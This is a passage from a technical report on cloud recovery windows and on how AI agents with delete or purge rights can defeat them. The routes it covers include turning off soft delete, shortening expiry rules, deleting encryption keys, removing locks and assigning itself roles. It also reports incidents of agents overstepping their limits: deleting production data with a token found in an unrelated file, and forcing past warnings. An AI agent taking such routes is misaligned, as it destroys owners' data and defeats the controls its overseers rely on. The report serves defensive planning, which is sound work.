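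Deletion speed matters at the extremes. A deletion that takes nine hours uses up most of a 12-hour queue, so it could leave very little time to save the first items.

### Choosing a window from the least-read data

Companies often set one recovery window for a whole bucket or vault, even though people open some of its files every hour and others once a year. Almost any window is long enough to protect the files people open often, so companies should base the window's length on the files people open least.

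There seems to be no standard method for choosing the length of a recovery window, but a company could derive one from the survival condition. It would first list the data it couldn't rebuild. For each set, it would find the longest normal gap between uses by someone who would recognise a loss. A nightly program that copies the files doesn't count unless it reports missing ones. The company would then add time for that person being away and for starting the undelete. The window needs to be at least as long as the largest total.

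Suppose it allows 17 days for a two-week holiday and two days to find the cause and start the undelete:

| Data | Longest gap between uses | Window needed | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly invoices | 31 days | 50 days | Google Cloud Storage, Azure Backup, Azure blobs |
| Quarterly tax records | 92 days | 111 days | Azure Backup, Azure blobs |
| Annual audit files | 365 days | 384 days | None of these |

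A company that can't justify 111 days for everything could move the tax records into a separate bucket or vault with a longer window.

Recovery windows protect regularly used data poorly if they are shorter than the gap between uses. If someone opens a folder every 90 days and an agent deletes it at a random moment in between, a 14-day window will expire before they next look for it 84% of the time, and a 30-day window 67% of the time. Only a window of at least 90 days removes this risk.

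Google is less keen on long windows. It lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices, and says there may not be a strong case for going beyond 60 because it finds most of its own problems by then. That is reasonable for a service with millions of users, where a widespread loss will soon affect someone who complains, but the reasoning is much weaker for an archive with one reader.

The forum post *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project* (santiago-restrepo, 2026) describes a loss that could have gone unnoticed for up to about three months, though no agent was involved. The user left a Railway project idle from about February 2026 and returned on 26 August to find both of its volumes gone, including one that had held the only copy of a database of automated workflows. According to Railway's automated reply, the subscription had lapsed some time after the May billing period,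 and the volumes were removed before the user came back. A 48-hour recovery window would almost certainly have closed long before the user returned, and even a 90-day window might have been barely long enough.

### When an alert can replace a longer window

An alert shortens N, so it can substitute for lengthening W. The quarterly tax records need a 111-day window if the company waits for someone to open them. Suppose instead that a program counts the files every night and alerts whoever is on duty. The count may come up to 24 hours after the deletion, the alert may then wait 63 hours over a weekend, and the staff may need another day to start the undelete. The total is 111 hours, which is less than five days. Google Cloud's default 7-day window would be long enough, but Railway's 48 hours would not.

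An alert that sometimes fails can still reduce risk as much as a longer recovery window would. Suppose an alert catches 90% of deletions in time and people discover the rest by chance, after 30 days on average. With a 14-day window, the alert cuts the risk that the window closes before anyone notices from 63% to about 6%. Without the alert, the owner would need an 83-day window, 69 days longer, to get the same result. If people would otherwise notice after three days on average, the same alert is equivalent to only seven extra days. Alerts therefore help most with data that people rarely open, provided that they work as well for deletions that are hard to notice as for obvious ones.

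Railway pairs its short window with an alert of this kind. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway told meirelon, a user trying to get rid of a volume, that it had emailed a restoration link when it queued the deletion. The owner then has 48 hours to read an email, which is far easier than noticing unprompted that a volume is missing. But the Friday evening problem remains unless the email reaches someone who reads it at weekends.

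The same exchange shows that Railway's API keeps listing a deleted volume for the whole 48 hours. Because the volume was still listed, meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and repeated the command. An alarm that only counts volumes would also miss the deletion until after the purge, so it has to check for volumes that are waiting for deletion.

An owner can't tell from the absence of an alert whether anything has been deleted. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* (2026), a Railway customer reports that a production volume was deleted at about 03:55 UTC on 29 July and that no restoration email came. Railway's automated reply was that the volume was still attached and almost full. Perhaps no email came because nothing had been deleted, but the customer couldn't distinguish that from a lost message and believed that the 48 hours were running out. A company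 can reduce this doubt by having its alarm send a short message every day, even when nothing is missing, so that a day without a message is a reason to check.

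## How can an agent with purge rights defeat the window?

The recovery window on a settings page means little if the agent that deletes the data can also purge it. The owner needs to know the effective window, which is the recovery time that really remains given everything the deleting credential is allowed to do. To find it, the owner lists every route by which the credential could permanently destroy the data, works out how long the data stays recoverable on each route, and takes the shortest time:

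E = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Each w is the time from the first command on a route until nobody can recover the data. If a credential can delete, the ordinary delete command is one of the routes, so E is never longer than the advertised window W.

Suppose a company keeps its files in an Azure storage account and has set a 30-day window for deleted blobs. The effective window for its live files depends on the agent's token:

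| What the token allows | Shortest route | Effective window |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting blobs | An ordinary delete | 30 days |
| Deleting blobs and changing the account's settings | Turning soft delete off, then deleting | Close to zero |
| Deleting the storage account | Deleting the account | Nothing guaranteed, perhaps 14 days |
| Assigning roles | Giving itself any of the permissions above | Close to zero |

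The owner should also count any other tokens the agent can read, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

The effective window describes the worst case. An agent that can purge may never do so, in which case the owner has the full window. Suppose the agent purges in a share p of its mistaken deletions, and people otherwise take m days on average to notice, with the same chance of noticing each day. With a window of W days, the chance of permanent loss is then p + (1 − p)e^(−W/m). If p is 5% and m is 10 days, a 14-day window fails 28% of the time and a 90-day window 5% of the time. No window can bring the risk below 5%, because a purge ends the window early. The value of p here is illustrative, as it is unclear how often agents purge.

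### The routes

The table lists nine kinds of route around the recovery window, with examples and the settings that block or slow them. It also shows whether each route can destroy data that was soft-deleted earlier, perhaps by someone else.

| Route | Where it exists | Can it destroy data already soft-deleted? | What closes or slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purging early | Azure Key Vault, AWS Secrets Manager | Yes | Purge protection in Key Vault, or a rule against forced deletion in Secrets Manager |
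| Using an interface with no window | Google Drive's API, the Windows command line | No | Giving the agent a tool that can only move files to the trash |
| Turning off or shortening retention | Google Cloud Storage, Azure Backup, Snowflake | Depends on the product | Withholding permission to change the setting, or always-on soft delete in Azure Backup |
| Deleting the parent | Azure storage accounts, Google Cloud projects | Yes | A lock or lien that the agent can't remove |
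| Overwriting | Azure page blobs and archived blobs | Sometimes | Immutable storage |
| Adding or tightening an expiry rule | Old versions in Amazon S3 | Yes | Withholding permission to edit the rules |
| Destroying the encryption key | AWS KMS, Azure Key Vault | Yes, if the key encrypts it | The mandatory delay in KMS, or purge protection in Key Vault |
| Filling a bin of limited size | The Windows Recycle Bin | Yes | A larger bin, or a copy elsewhere |
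| Changing the clock | Possible on servers that a company runs itself | Yes | Withholding permission to set the clock |

### Purge commands and retention settings

The vendor's permission design determines whether a token that can delete can also purge. Microsoft has separate delete and purge permissions for key vaults, but AWS doesn't separate them for secrets.

Forced deletion in Secrets Manager also works on a secret that is already waiting to be deleted. AWS publishes instructions for finding such a secret and permanently deleting it from the command line. An agent could therefore destroy a secret that someone deleted last week and planned to restore.

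AWS advises customers to use the *forceDeleteWithoutRecovery* option with caution. AWS notes that the permanent deletion runs in the background and may take a short time, but an owner shouldn't count on that delay to recover the secret.

Copies of a secret in other AWS regions have no recovery window. A customer must delete these copies before deleting the main secret, and AWS removes each one immediately. Even if the customer later restores the main secret, programs that relied on a copy will keep failing until someone recreates the copy.

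Key Vault customers can no longer turn soft delete off, so an agent can't remove the window that way. Microsoft had enabled soft delete on all vaults as of February 2025, according to Trend Micro, a security company. But purge protection, the optional lock that blocks purges until the window ends, is off by default, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Azure Key Vault Purge protection is not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. Without that lock, an agent with purge rights can delete data and purge it within seconds, even though soft delete is permanently on.

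Palo Alto Networks, which sells software that scans companies' code for risky settings, rates missing purge protection as a low-severity problem. That seems too lenient for a vault that an agent has permission to purge. Powerpipe's *Control*, an automated check for Azure's managed hardware key stores, treats the risk as more serious, warning that a malicious insider could delete and purge one. With purge protection on, nobody at the company or at Microsoft can purge the store until its retention period ends.

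The effect of changing a retention setting on already deleted data depends on the product. In Google Cloud Storage and Azure's blob storage, a change applies only to later deletions. In Azure Backup, turning off soft delete also leaves previously deleted backups in the soft-deleted state. To destroy them at once, an agent would have to undelete them and then delete them again with soft delete off. In Snowflake, shortening the Time Travel setting can end the window early for data that has already been deleted.

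An agent might also get around a tool that blocks a change to a setting. In *Disable soft delete for blob and containers in storage account registry module*, a Terraform forum thread, a user wants to turn off soft delete for an Azure storage account, but Azure doesn't allow a retention period of zero days. A reply suggests creating the account as usual and then changing the setting through a different Terraform add-on. An agent could find that advice as easily as a person could. Blocking one tool leaves the others available, so the owner has to withhold the permission to change the setting.

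### Routes that never touch the bin

An agent can destroy old data without sending a delete command by changing an expiry rule. Suppose an S3 bucket removes noncurrent versions after 30 days, and an agent trying to save money shortens this to one day. S3 applies the new rule to existing versions as well as later ones, so nearly a month of recoverable files becomes due for removal. An alarm that counts delete commands sent with the agent's token would probably miss this, because the agent only edited a setting.

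Overwriting can also evade a recovery window, because an agent that saves an empty file over a full one hasn't deleted anything. Azure's soft delete doesn't fully protect archived blobs and page blobs from being overwritten. In an account without versioning, uploading a blob of a different type can destroy a soft-deleted blob of the same name.

An agent can shorten the window for data it has no permission to delete by deleting the key that encrypts the data. Suppose a company encrypts its files with an AWS KMS key and keeps deleted files for 90 days. An agent that can schedule the key's deletion can choose a seven-day wait. Unless someone cancels the deletion in that time, every file encrypted with the key becomes unreadable, including those in the bin. This cuts the effective window from 90 days to seven, and a nightly file count would not reveal the loss because the files still exist.

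KMS at least guarantees those seven days. In another forum thread, *Create a KMS key without scheduled deletion*, a user asks whether Terraform can create a key without the deletion delay, and concludes from the documentation that it seems impossible. The delay may inconvenience someone clearing up a test project, but an agent can't skip it either.

An agent can often defeat the window fastest by deleting the parent resource that contains the data, because one command can remove thousands of items along with the settings that protect them. The owner has to work out how long the data would remain recoverable after a deletion at each level above it.

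An agent can defeat a bin of limited size without purge rights by filling it. The Windows Recycle Bin has a maximum size for each drive, and Windows removes older items to make room for new ones. If a person deletes a folder of contracts and an agent then moves a large collection of videos to the bin, the contracts may be lost. Azure and Google Cloud Storage instead keep soft-deleted data for the full retention period and charge for the space.

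Changing the clock is the most speculative of these routes. Customers can't change the clock a cloud provider uses to measure recovery windows, but an administrator can usually change the clock on a company's own backup server. If the backup software only compares each item's expiry date with the server's clock, moving that clock forward 30 days would make a 30-day window expire at once. An agent might do this by mistake while trying to fix a login error caused by a wrong date. Some storage products may have safeguards against such jumps, so an owner should check for them before relying on such a window.

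### How an agent ends up purging

An agent can purge data while doing ordinary work, because soft-deleted items get in the way of several common tasks. An agent told to reduce a storage bill may purge them first because they cost money, nobody uses them, and removing them breaks no running program. They may also appear in listings, as meirelon's volume did on Railway, and make it look as if a deletion failed.

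Reserved names are probably the most common obstacle. Suppose an agent rebuilding a test system deletes an old AWS secret so that it can create a new one with the same name. Secrets Manager rejects the new secret because the old one still exists. A support article from HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, covers a similar error, where AWS rejects an operation because a secret is marked for deletion. The article attributes the error to the 30-day recovery window and describes the AWS option that deletes a secret without one.

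The article helps a person who knows that the secret is worthless, but an agent that looks up the error may follow the same advice without knowing whether anyone needs the old password. The agent could instead restore the old secret and update it, or choose another name, but neither is the most direct way to clear the error.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that error messages often lead agents to bypass protections. When a database tool stops at a warning and no person is present to answer it, the error text may name the option that overrides the warning. An agent trying to complete its command then uses that option. Madden describes a case in which an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables, because the project's settings pointed to the production database and the tool did not check for this.

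Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma, a database tool designed to avoid these errors, so he has a reason to blame older tools rather than agents. The 87 tables were also live, not soft-deleted. Still, the case involved the same steps that would lead to a purge: a protection blocks the task, the error message includes instructions for getting past it, and the agent has the necessary permission.

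There can also be good reasons to purge. In the forum thread *Key vault soft delete vs purge behaviors*, a user wants to ensure that nobody can restore a deleted key vault, because its secrets could otherwise reach a different user of the vault. A company that forbids all purges would have to handle such cases another way, perhaps by replacing the secrets so that the old ones no longer work. A reviewer may therefore find an agent's reason for purging sensible even when the agent has chosen the wrong vault.

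### Infrastructure tools that purge by default

Some tools let an agent purge data without knowing it. Terraform, for example, controls each cloud through an add-on called a provider, and its Azure provider can purge certain resources whenever it deletes them. OpenFabr's *The Features Block*, a copy of the documentation for version 3 of the provider, shows that this is the default for key vaults and for the keys, secrets and certificates in them. The same default applies to managed hardware key stores, App Configuration stores (which hold programs' settings), API Management services and Cognitive Services accounts.

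These defaults apply when a configuration leaves the provider's "features" block empty. When an agent removes a vault through Terraform, the provider deletes and purges it in one operation if the vault lacks purge protection and Terraform's credential includes the purge permission. If the credential lacks that permission, the purge should fail and leave the vault recoverable.

Terraform's defaults largely undo the two-step design that Microsoft describes as a safeguard. Someone who deletes a vault in the Azure portal has 90 days to recover it, but may have no time at all if they use Terraform with its defaults. At DataTalks.Club, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command on AWS. On Azure, the same mistake could also have purged any unprotected key vaults.

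By default, the provider also recovers a soft-deleted vault when someone creates a vault with the same name. HashiCorp's *Guide* for contributors to the provider includes a test with this recovery turned off, in which Terraform stops with an error about an existing soft-deleted vault. With recovery on, an agent can reuse the name without purging anything, so a company could keep automatic recovery and turn off automatic purging.

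The guide's sample code also turns purging on by default. Under the guide's rules, a new setting must start with the provider's existing behaviour so that an update doesn't break customers' systems. This generally sensible rule can preserve an unsafe default for years. HashiCorp does sometimes change such defaults. In the version 3 documentation, it also listed Log Analytics workspaces, which store activity records, among the resources purged by default, but announced that version 4 would stop purging them.

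The provider has since reached version 5, but HashiCorp's *Terraform AzureRM provider 5.0 now generally available* doesn't mention purging among the main changes. Companies should therefore write the purge setting they want into their configuration, which also protects them if a default changes later.

Terraform's AWS provider is safer by default because it keeps a deleted secret for 30 days unless the configuration sets another period. But it also accepts a period of zero days, which forces deletion without recovery. Someone who often rebuilds a test system might choose zero to avoid name conflicts. If an agent copies that configuration to set up a production system, deleted production secrets will also be unrecoverable, and nobody may notice until one is lost.

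By default, Terraform's Azure provider deletes a virtual machine's system disk along with the machine. But it checks that a resource group, Azure's container for related services, is empty before deleting it. This prevents an agent from removing a whole group with one careless Terraform command, though the agent could turn off the check or use another tool.

### Storm-0501

Criminals have already used several of these routes. In August 2025, Microsoft described an attack by Storm-0501, its name for a group that copies companies' cloud data, destroys the originals and demands a ransom. The group had broken into a large company's own network and tried to reach its Azure data by logging in as several privileged users, but the company's login checks blocked it. It then found an account meant for programs that had the highest administrative role and no second login step.

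The group reset the account's password and registered its own device for the second step of signing in. It then used the account to gain the right to assign roles in Azure and made itself an owner of every Azure subscription it could reach. If a credential can assign roles, its effective recovery window is therefore only as long as that of the most powerful role available. An agent's account could be just as dangerous if a company gave it broad permissions to save time.

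After copying the data, the group deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points and groups of backups. It focused on parent resources, deleting as many storage accounts as it could.

Some deletions failed because the company used resource locks, which block deletion even by an owner, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from deleting or overwriting blobs. The group deleted several of the locks and policies, then continued deleting data. If the credential used to delete data can also remove a lock, the lock only adds a step.

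Some immutability policies stopped the group from deleting data. Microsoft doesn't explain why these policies held, but Azure customers can lock a policy so that nobody can delete it. The policies didn't prevent encryption, so the group tried to make the data unreadable instead. It created a new key vault and key, encrypted the remaining storage accounts with the key and then deleted the key.

Soft delete defeated this last step, because Key Vault keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default and the company could recover the key. This is good evidence that a recovery window can work against a determined attacker, but it may have worked here only because the attacker didn't try to purge the key. An owner of an Azure subscription normally has the right to purge, and Microsoft mentions no attempt to do so. Microsoft advises customers to turn on purge protection.

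An agent could take some of the same steps without any criminal purpose. If someone asks it to remove an unused storage account, it may get the same error the group got. With an owner's permissions, it could delete the lock and try again. If it had chosen the wrong account, the lock would have delayed the loss by only a few seconds.

### What agents have done so far

In the published incidents, agents have mostly destroyed data through routes that bypass the bin, such as the interfaces with no recovery window at PocketOS and in the Antigravity case. None of the accounts describes an agent that soft-deleted data and then purged it, or emptied a bin to free space, but such purges may be hard to recognise. An owner who finds an empty bin may assume that the window has expired, especially if the deletion happened weeks earlier and the logs no longer cover it. If Terraform purged a vault by default,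 the owner may blame the original delete command and never learn that a recovery window existed.

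## How can the right to purge be kept from the agent?

An agent that works on live data needs a valid token, so login checks won't stop it from purging that data. A control against purging has to work even when the agent sends a valid command with a valid token.

### Separate permissions and narrower tokens

The simplest control is to let the agent delete but not purge. On Azure, an administrator gives the agent a role, and Azure checks that role whenever the agent sends a command. Key Vault has a separate role for purging. For backups, Microsoft's *Use Azure role-based access control to manage Azure Backup recovery points* describes a Backup Operator role that lets an agent do most backup work but not stop a backup and delete its data. Turning off soft delete requires the more powerful Backup Contributor role, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup*.

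An administrator can let an agent delete but not purge only where the vendor separates the two permissions. In AWS Secrets Manager, the administrator has to write an extra rule that denies forced deletion. The restriction also fails if the agent can assign roles, as Storm-0501 did, or can use somebody else's token.

PocketOS lost its database through such a token. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, quotes Crane's complaint that Railway gave no warning of how much the token allowed. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. He writes that the agent's token had account-wide access, and that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

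Railway has four kinds of credential:

| Credential | What it reaches | What an agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | All of the user's projects |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Every project in the workspace, live or test |
| Project token | One environment in one project | The data in that environment |
| OAuth, a sign-in through the browser | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Whatever the user selected, within the user's own role |

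Railway advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. A project token for staging would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, if the agent had found no broader token on the same computer. But Railway only describes where each token works and doesn't mention any limit on which commands it allows. An agent with a project token for the live environment can presumably still delete the live volume, and the owner then depends on the 48-hour window to recover it.

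OAuth avoids leaving a long-lasting token in a file. An agent can connect with OAuth through Railway's MCP server, which offers it a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. An agent that can also run commands on the user's computer could still find an old token there and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. An app using OAuth can also request a refresh token, which Railway says lets the app keep its access without asking the user to sign in again.

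Companies can also limit the permissions of the person whose login the agent uses. Railway's access groups, which determine the projects a member can open, apply to the API and agent tools as well as the dashboard. If a member has several permissions for the same project, Railway applies the highest, so adding a narrow permission doesn't cancel a broad one.

### Purge protection in Key Vault

Purge protection, the optional lock on Azure key vaults, applies to everyone regardless of role. Microsoft says that once it is on, no administrator can override it or turn it off. It therefore still applies if an agent makes itself an owner of the whole subscription.

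An agent can still delete the vault, and programs that need its keys will fail until someone recovers it. The owner also can't free the vault's name before the recovery window ends.

Purge protection lasts only as long as the vault's recovery window. If an agent creates a vault with a seven-day window, the owner can't lengthen it later. Many vaults that hold encryption keys should already have purge protection, because Microsoft says most Azure services that use Key Vault, such as Storage, require it.

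### Approval by a second person

Azure Backup can require a second person's approval through a Resource Guard, a separate Azure resource that someone other than the backup administrator must own. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes the procedure:

1. A security administrator creates the guard and lets the backup administrator view it.
2. The backup administrator links the backup vault to the guard.
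3. When someone sends a protected command, Azure checks for a role on the guard as well as on the vault. An agent with full rights over the vault alone gets an error.
4. The agent, or the person running it, asks the security administrator for the "Backup MUA Operator" role.
5. If the security administrator grants the role, the command works. The security administrator then has to remove the role.

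The guard always covers turning off soft delete and removing the guard's own protection. It also covers deleting backups, shortening their retention and disabling immutability, unless the owner excludes them. An exclusion applies to every vault linked to the guard. The guard does not cover commands sent to the original data, so an agent can still delete the live server without approval.

If the guard is in the same subscription as the vault and the agent owns that subscription, the agent can give itself the role. Microsoft rates the protection as strongest when the guard is in a different tenant, a separate Azure directory with its own users and administrators.

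The approval can cover more than one deletion because the security administrator grants a role for a period of time. If the administrator approves the removal of a single obsolete backup, the agent can delete any other backup it has rights over in the linked vaults until the role ends. An agent that works under a person's login would also gain any role that the person obtained for another task. Microsoft advises setting start and end dates for each role and regularly reviewing the active ones.

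AWS's Multi-party approval mainly controls who can recover data, rather than who can purge it. It works with what AWS calls logically air-gapped vaults, whose backups nobody can delete early. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends that a company set up a second AWS organisation for recovery and choose a team of approvers there. When someone requests access to the vault from a recovery account, AWS emails the team and opens a voting session. The request succeeds once enough members approve it, and fails if enough refuse or time runs out.

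AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026), a draft for its European cloud, lists four protected operations. They grant or revoke access for restoring data, and attach or detach an approval team. None deletes a backup, so a company that wants a second person to approve ordinary AWS deletions needs another arrangement.

People may also approve requests out of habit. An administrator who has seen 50 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Requiring more approvers helps less than it seems to, because each may assume that the others have checked. If three approvers each let through half of bad requests, 12.5% would pass all three if they acted independently, but more would pass if they relied on each other. It is better to make requests rare. If the agent leaves deleted data to expire by itself, it will almost never need to request a purge, and any request will stand out.

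Another agent could also give the approval. Since May 2026, AWS approvers have had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, according to AWS (2026). This stops an agent that has only a stolen login, but probably not one that can use the approver's browser and read their email. On Azure, the security administrator approves by assigning a role, and a program with that administrator's credentials can do the same.

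Some companies may use a second agent to review purge requests. The reviewer could catch an obvious mistake, such as a request to delete live data, if it looks up the item itself. But it will probably approve the request if it reads only the first agent's description and that agent has mistaken live backups for test data.

### Delays before a setting changes

A service can also make people wait before they weaken a protection, as Amazon's Recycle Bin does with its locked retention rules. Even someone with the necessary permission must unlock the rule and then wait 7 to 30 days before editing or deleting it. The customer chooses the delay when locking the rule and can't change it afterwards.

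Suppose a locked rule keeps deleted snapshots for 90 days and has a seven-day delay. An agent that may manage retention rules unlocks it on 1 March. On 8 March it deletes the rule and then the snapshots, which are now gone permanently. Counting from the agent's first command, the effective window is seven days instead of 90. In general, if W is the bin's window and D is the delay:

E = min(W, D)

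The delay D can't exceed 30 days, so keeping snapshots for longer than that adds no protection against an agent that can change the rule and return later. The bin holds volumes for at most seven days, so even the shortest delay is long enough for them.

The delay gives the owner time to act only if someone learns that a rule is being unlocked. AWS recommends an automatic notification whenever a rule's lock changes. The owner can lock the rule again during the delay, which resets the waiting period.

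An agent trying to finish a task in one session will probably give up if it has to wait a week for the rule to unlock. But the rule then stays unlocked until someone locks it again, so another agent can delete it months later without any delay. Customers also can't lock rules that apply only to items with certain tags, or region-wide rules that exclude items with certain tags.

### Locked vaults and write-once backups

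Immutable vaults block early deletion. In Azure Backup, the immutability setting has three states: disabled, enabled, and enabled and locked. In both enabled states, Azure rejects any command to delete a recovery point before it expires or to shorten its retention period. The owner can still lengthen retention.

*Achieve Enhanced Security for Azure Backup* (nandinibajaj, 2024) explains that a Backup Contributor can disable immutability while it is enabled but not locked. An agent with that role could do so and then delete everything. Once the setting is locked, nobody can reverse it. Azure then also uses write-once storage, which prevents changes at the storage level, though Microsoft is still extending this to more regions.

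AWS Backup makes the same distinction under different names. Users with enough permission can remove a lock in governance mode. In compliance mode, nobody, including AWS, can remove the lock after a grace time of at least three days. Until then, an agent with the right permission can still remove it.

A person or agent setting up the lock from the command line can easily choose the weaker governance mode by accident. The two commands in AWS's guide differ only in the option that sets the number of days in the grace time, and leaving it out creates a governance lock. An owner who later checks the vault should look for the date on which the lock becomes permanent, not just the word "Locked".

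Snowflake offers write-once backups of tables, schemas (groups of tables) and whole databases. They became generally available on 10 December 2025, according to Snowflake's *General availability of WORM backups* (2025). Once a customer adds a retention lock to the policy for a set of backups, no role, including the account administrator, can delete a backup in that set before it expires. Snowflake's support staff can't remove the lock either.

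Snowflake's *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage* explains that the lock also blocks deletion of the schema, database or account that contains unexpired backups, so an agent cannot remove the backups by deleting what contains them. Only deleting the customer's entire Snowflake organisation removes locked backups, and that requires Snowflake's support team. Snowflake also has a "legal hold" that prevents deletion, but a privileged user can lift it, so it gives less protection against an agent with administrator rights.

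A lock protects existing backups but doesn't guarantee new ones. On Azure, an agent can stop new backups to an immutable vault as long as it keeps the old ones. Snowflake ties each set of table backups to the original table's internal ID. If an agent deletes the table and creates another with the same name, Snowflake can't add backups of the new table to the old set. The owner might discover this only after the last locked backup expires. Backing up the whole schema or database instead avoids the problem.

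Owners can't undo a lock they set wrongly. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, a user had accidentally put a backup with "forever" retention in a locked vault meant to keep backups for six days. The user was told that after the grace time, the only way to remove the backup was to close the AWS account, which would delete all the other backups too.

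A maximum retention period might have prevented this, because AWS then rejects new backups with a longer retention period. But the maximum is optional and doesn't apply to backups already in the vault. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes a rule that limits the retention periods anyone in an organisation can choose for a lock.

The risk of a wrong setting is a good reason to test a lock before making it permanent, but not a reason to avoid locks. Azure customers can use the enabled state as a trial, and AWS customers can lengthen the grace time. Snowflake's lock is irreversible as soon as the customer applies it to a set of backups, so it is safer to start with a short expiry period. The customer can lengthen that period later but can't shorten it. A company should also deny its agents permission to create locks, because an agent could set a very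 long retention period by mistake. AWS accepts periods of up to 36,500 days, about 100 years.

### Copies that the agent's account doesn't control

A copy in a separate account protects against an agent with full rights over the production account, as long as the agent has no credentials for the separate one. AWS designed its logically air-gapped vault for such copies. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the vault always has a compliance lock, keeps every copy for at least seven days and lets other accounts restore from it. AWS also encrypts the vault with a key that AWS owns, so an agent can't make the copies unreadable by deleting one of the customer's keys. AWS has excluded some kinds of backup from the vault, including those of Amazon RDS databases, so owners should check the current list.

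AWS stores these copies in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service. If an agent or attacker closes the customer's account, an approval team can still reach the copies until the post-closure period ends, provided the customer set up the team beforehand. Without such a team, the customer may have intact backups but no quick way to open them. If someone takes over the account's root login, the most powerful one, AWS says the customer has to regain access through its support staff.

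Providers may also hold copies that no customer credential can reach. Such copies probably saved the data of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. But Railway doesn't promise to restore its disaster backups after a customer's own token deletes something. Customers usually can't see these copies, test them or find out how old they are. An owner should ask the provider about them after an accident, but shouldn't rely on them as a backup.

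### One agent, four configurations

Suppose a company backs up a server every day and keeps each backup for 30 days. An agent has full rights over the production account and no rights elsewhere. It deletes the server and then tries to destroy all 30 backups. The first three configurations below use Azure Backup, and the fourth uses AWS.

If soft delete is a vault's only protection, and the vault is in a region where a program can still turn soft delete off, an agent can do so and then delete the backups permanently. Deleting the backups first would barely slow the agent down. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether turning off soft delete purges backups that are already soft-deleted, but if it doesn't, the agent can undelete them and delete them again. If the agent used only ordinary delete commands and left soft delete on, the owner would have 14 days to recover everything.

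**Nobody can disable soft delete once it is set to always-on.** The agent can then soft-delete the backups but not purge them. All 30 stay recoverable for 14 days, or for up to 180 if the company chose a longer window before the deletion.

With second-person approval, the guard is in another tenant and covers every operation it can. The agent's commands to delete backups fail, and the security administrator refuses its request for approval. All 30 backups remain, and each expires on its normal date.

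Keeping a locked copy of each backup in another account puts it out of the agent's reach. For example, AWS Backup can copy each day's backup to a logically air-gapped vault in a separate account and keep the copy for 30 days. If the agent deletes the backups in the production account, the deletion is permanent because AWS Backup doesn't soft-delete them, but the 30 copies in the vault survive until they expire.

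The owner's options depend on when someone notices:

| Configuration | Backups recoverable after 10 days | Backups recoverable after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete only, which the agent turns off | 0 | 0 |
| Soft delete that nobody can disable, 14-day window | 30 | 0 |
| Second-person approval, refused | 20 | 9 |
| Locked copy in another account | 20 | 9 |

Always-on soft delete works best if someone notices the deletion within two weeks, because Azure keeps even backups that would normally have expired. After that, data can be restored only if the deletion request was refused or a locked copy exists. A company that expects to discover deletions slowly can keep locked copies for longer than 30 days.

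In the third configuration, if the security administrator approves the request, the agent's new role also lets it turn off soft delete, and the backups are as exposed as in the first configuration. But if the vault also has always-on soft delete, the owner still has 14 days to recover backups deleted after a careless approval.

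## What does a longer window cost, and what can it not restore?

A company that lengthens its recovery window has to store deleted data for longer, including personal data that people may have asked it to erase. The later days of the window are also worth less than the first ones, because people keep working after a deletion and restoring the old data may overwrite what they have done since.

### Paying for deleted data

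The extra storage is roughly the volume deleted per day multiplied by the length of the window. If a company deletes 500 GB a day and keeps it for 30 days, it will hold about 15 TB of deleted data after the first month. A 90-day window would hold 45 TB and a 180-day window 90 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the three windows would add about $300, $900 and $1,800 to the monthly bill.

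The total amount of data a company stores doesn't affect this sum. Even a year-long window adds no cost for a 200 TB archive that nobody changes, while a small folder can be expensive to protect if programs constantly replace its files. On services that keep overwritten contents, a program that saves a 1 GB file 20 times a day adds 600 GB under a 30-day window. Rarely opened data, which needs the longest window, is therefore often the cheapest to protect. Agents that create and delete many temporary files could raise the cost considerably, so a company should put those files in a separate bucket with a short window.

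If an agent deletes 100 TB, the company at first keeps paying for the same 100 TB. Restoring the data can raise the bill, at least on Google Cloud, which keeps the soft-deleted copy alongside the restored one. If the company restores everything on day 2 of a 90-day window, it pays for 200 TB over the next 88 days.

Azure Backup's default 14-day window is free. With a longer window, only the last 14 days are free. In Microsoft's example, a customer with a 60-day window recovers a backup 52 days after its deletion. The customer pays standard rates for the first 46 days (60 minus 14) and nothing for the other six.

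For a recovery on day r of a window of W days, where W is at least 14, the number of charged days is therefore r or W − 14, whichever is smaller:

| Window | Days charged if recovered on day 10 | Days charged if recovered on day 52 | Days charged if never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | Too late to recover | 0 |
| 60 days | 10 | 46 | 46 |
| 180 days | 10 | 52 | 166 |

An owner who extends the window to 60 days therefore pays even for a quick recovery that would have been free under the default. The free days don't apply to operational disk backups or to the snapshots used to restore virtual machines quickly. Microsoft bills for both as long as they exist.

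### Erasure requests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. The organisation must erase the data "without undue delay" and respond within one month. UK law is very similar. According to *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), an organisation can take two more months if a request is complex or the same person has made several.

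In one of the ICO's examples, an organisation receives a request on 3 September and has until 3 October to comply. If it deletes the person's files on that last day, they stay recoverable until 2 November with a 30-day window, or until 1 January with a 90-day window, about four months after the request.

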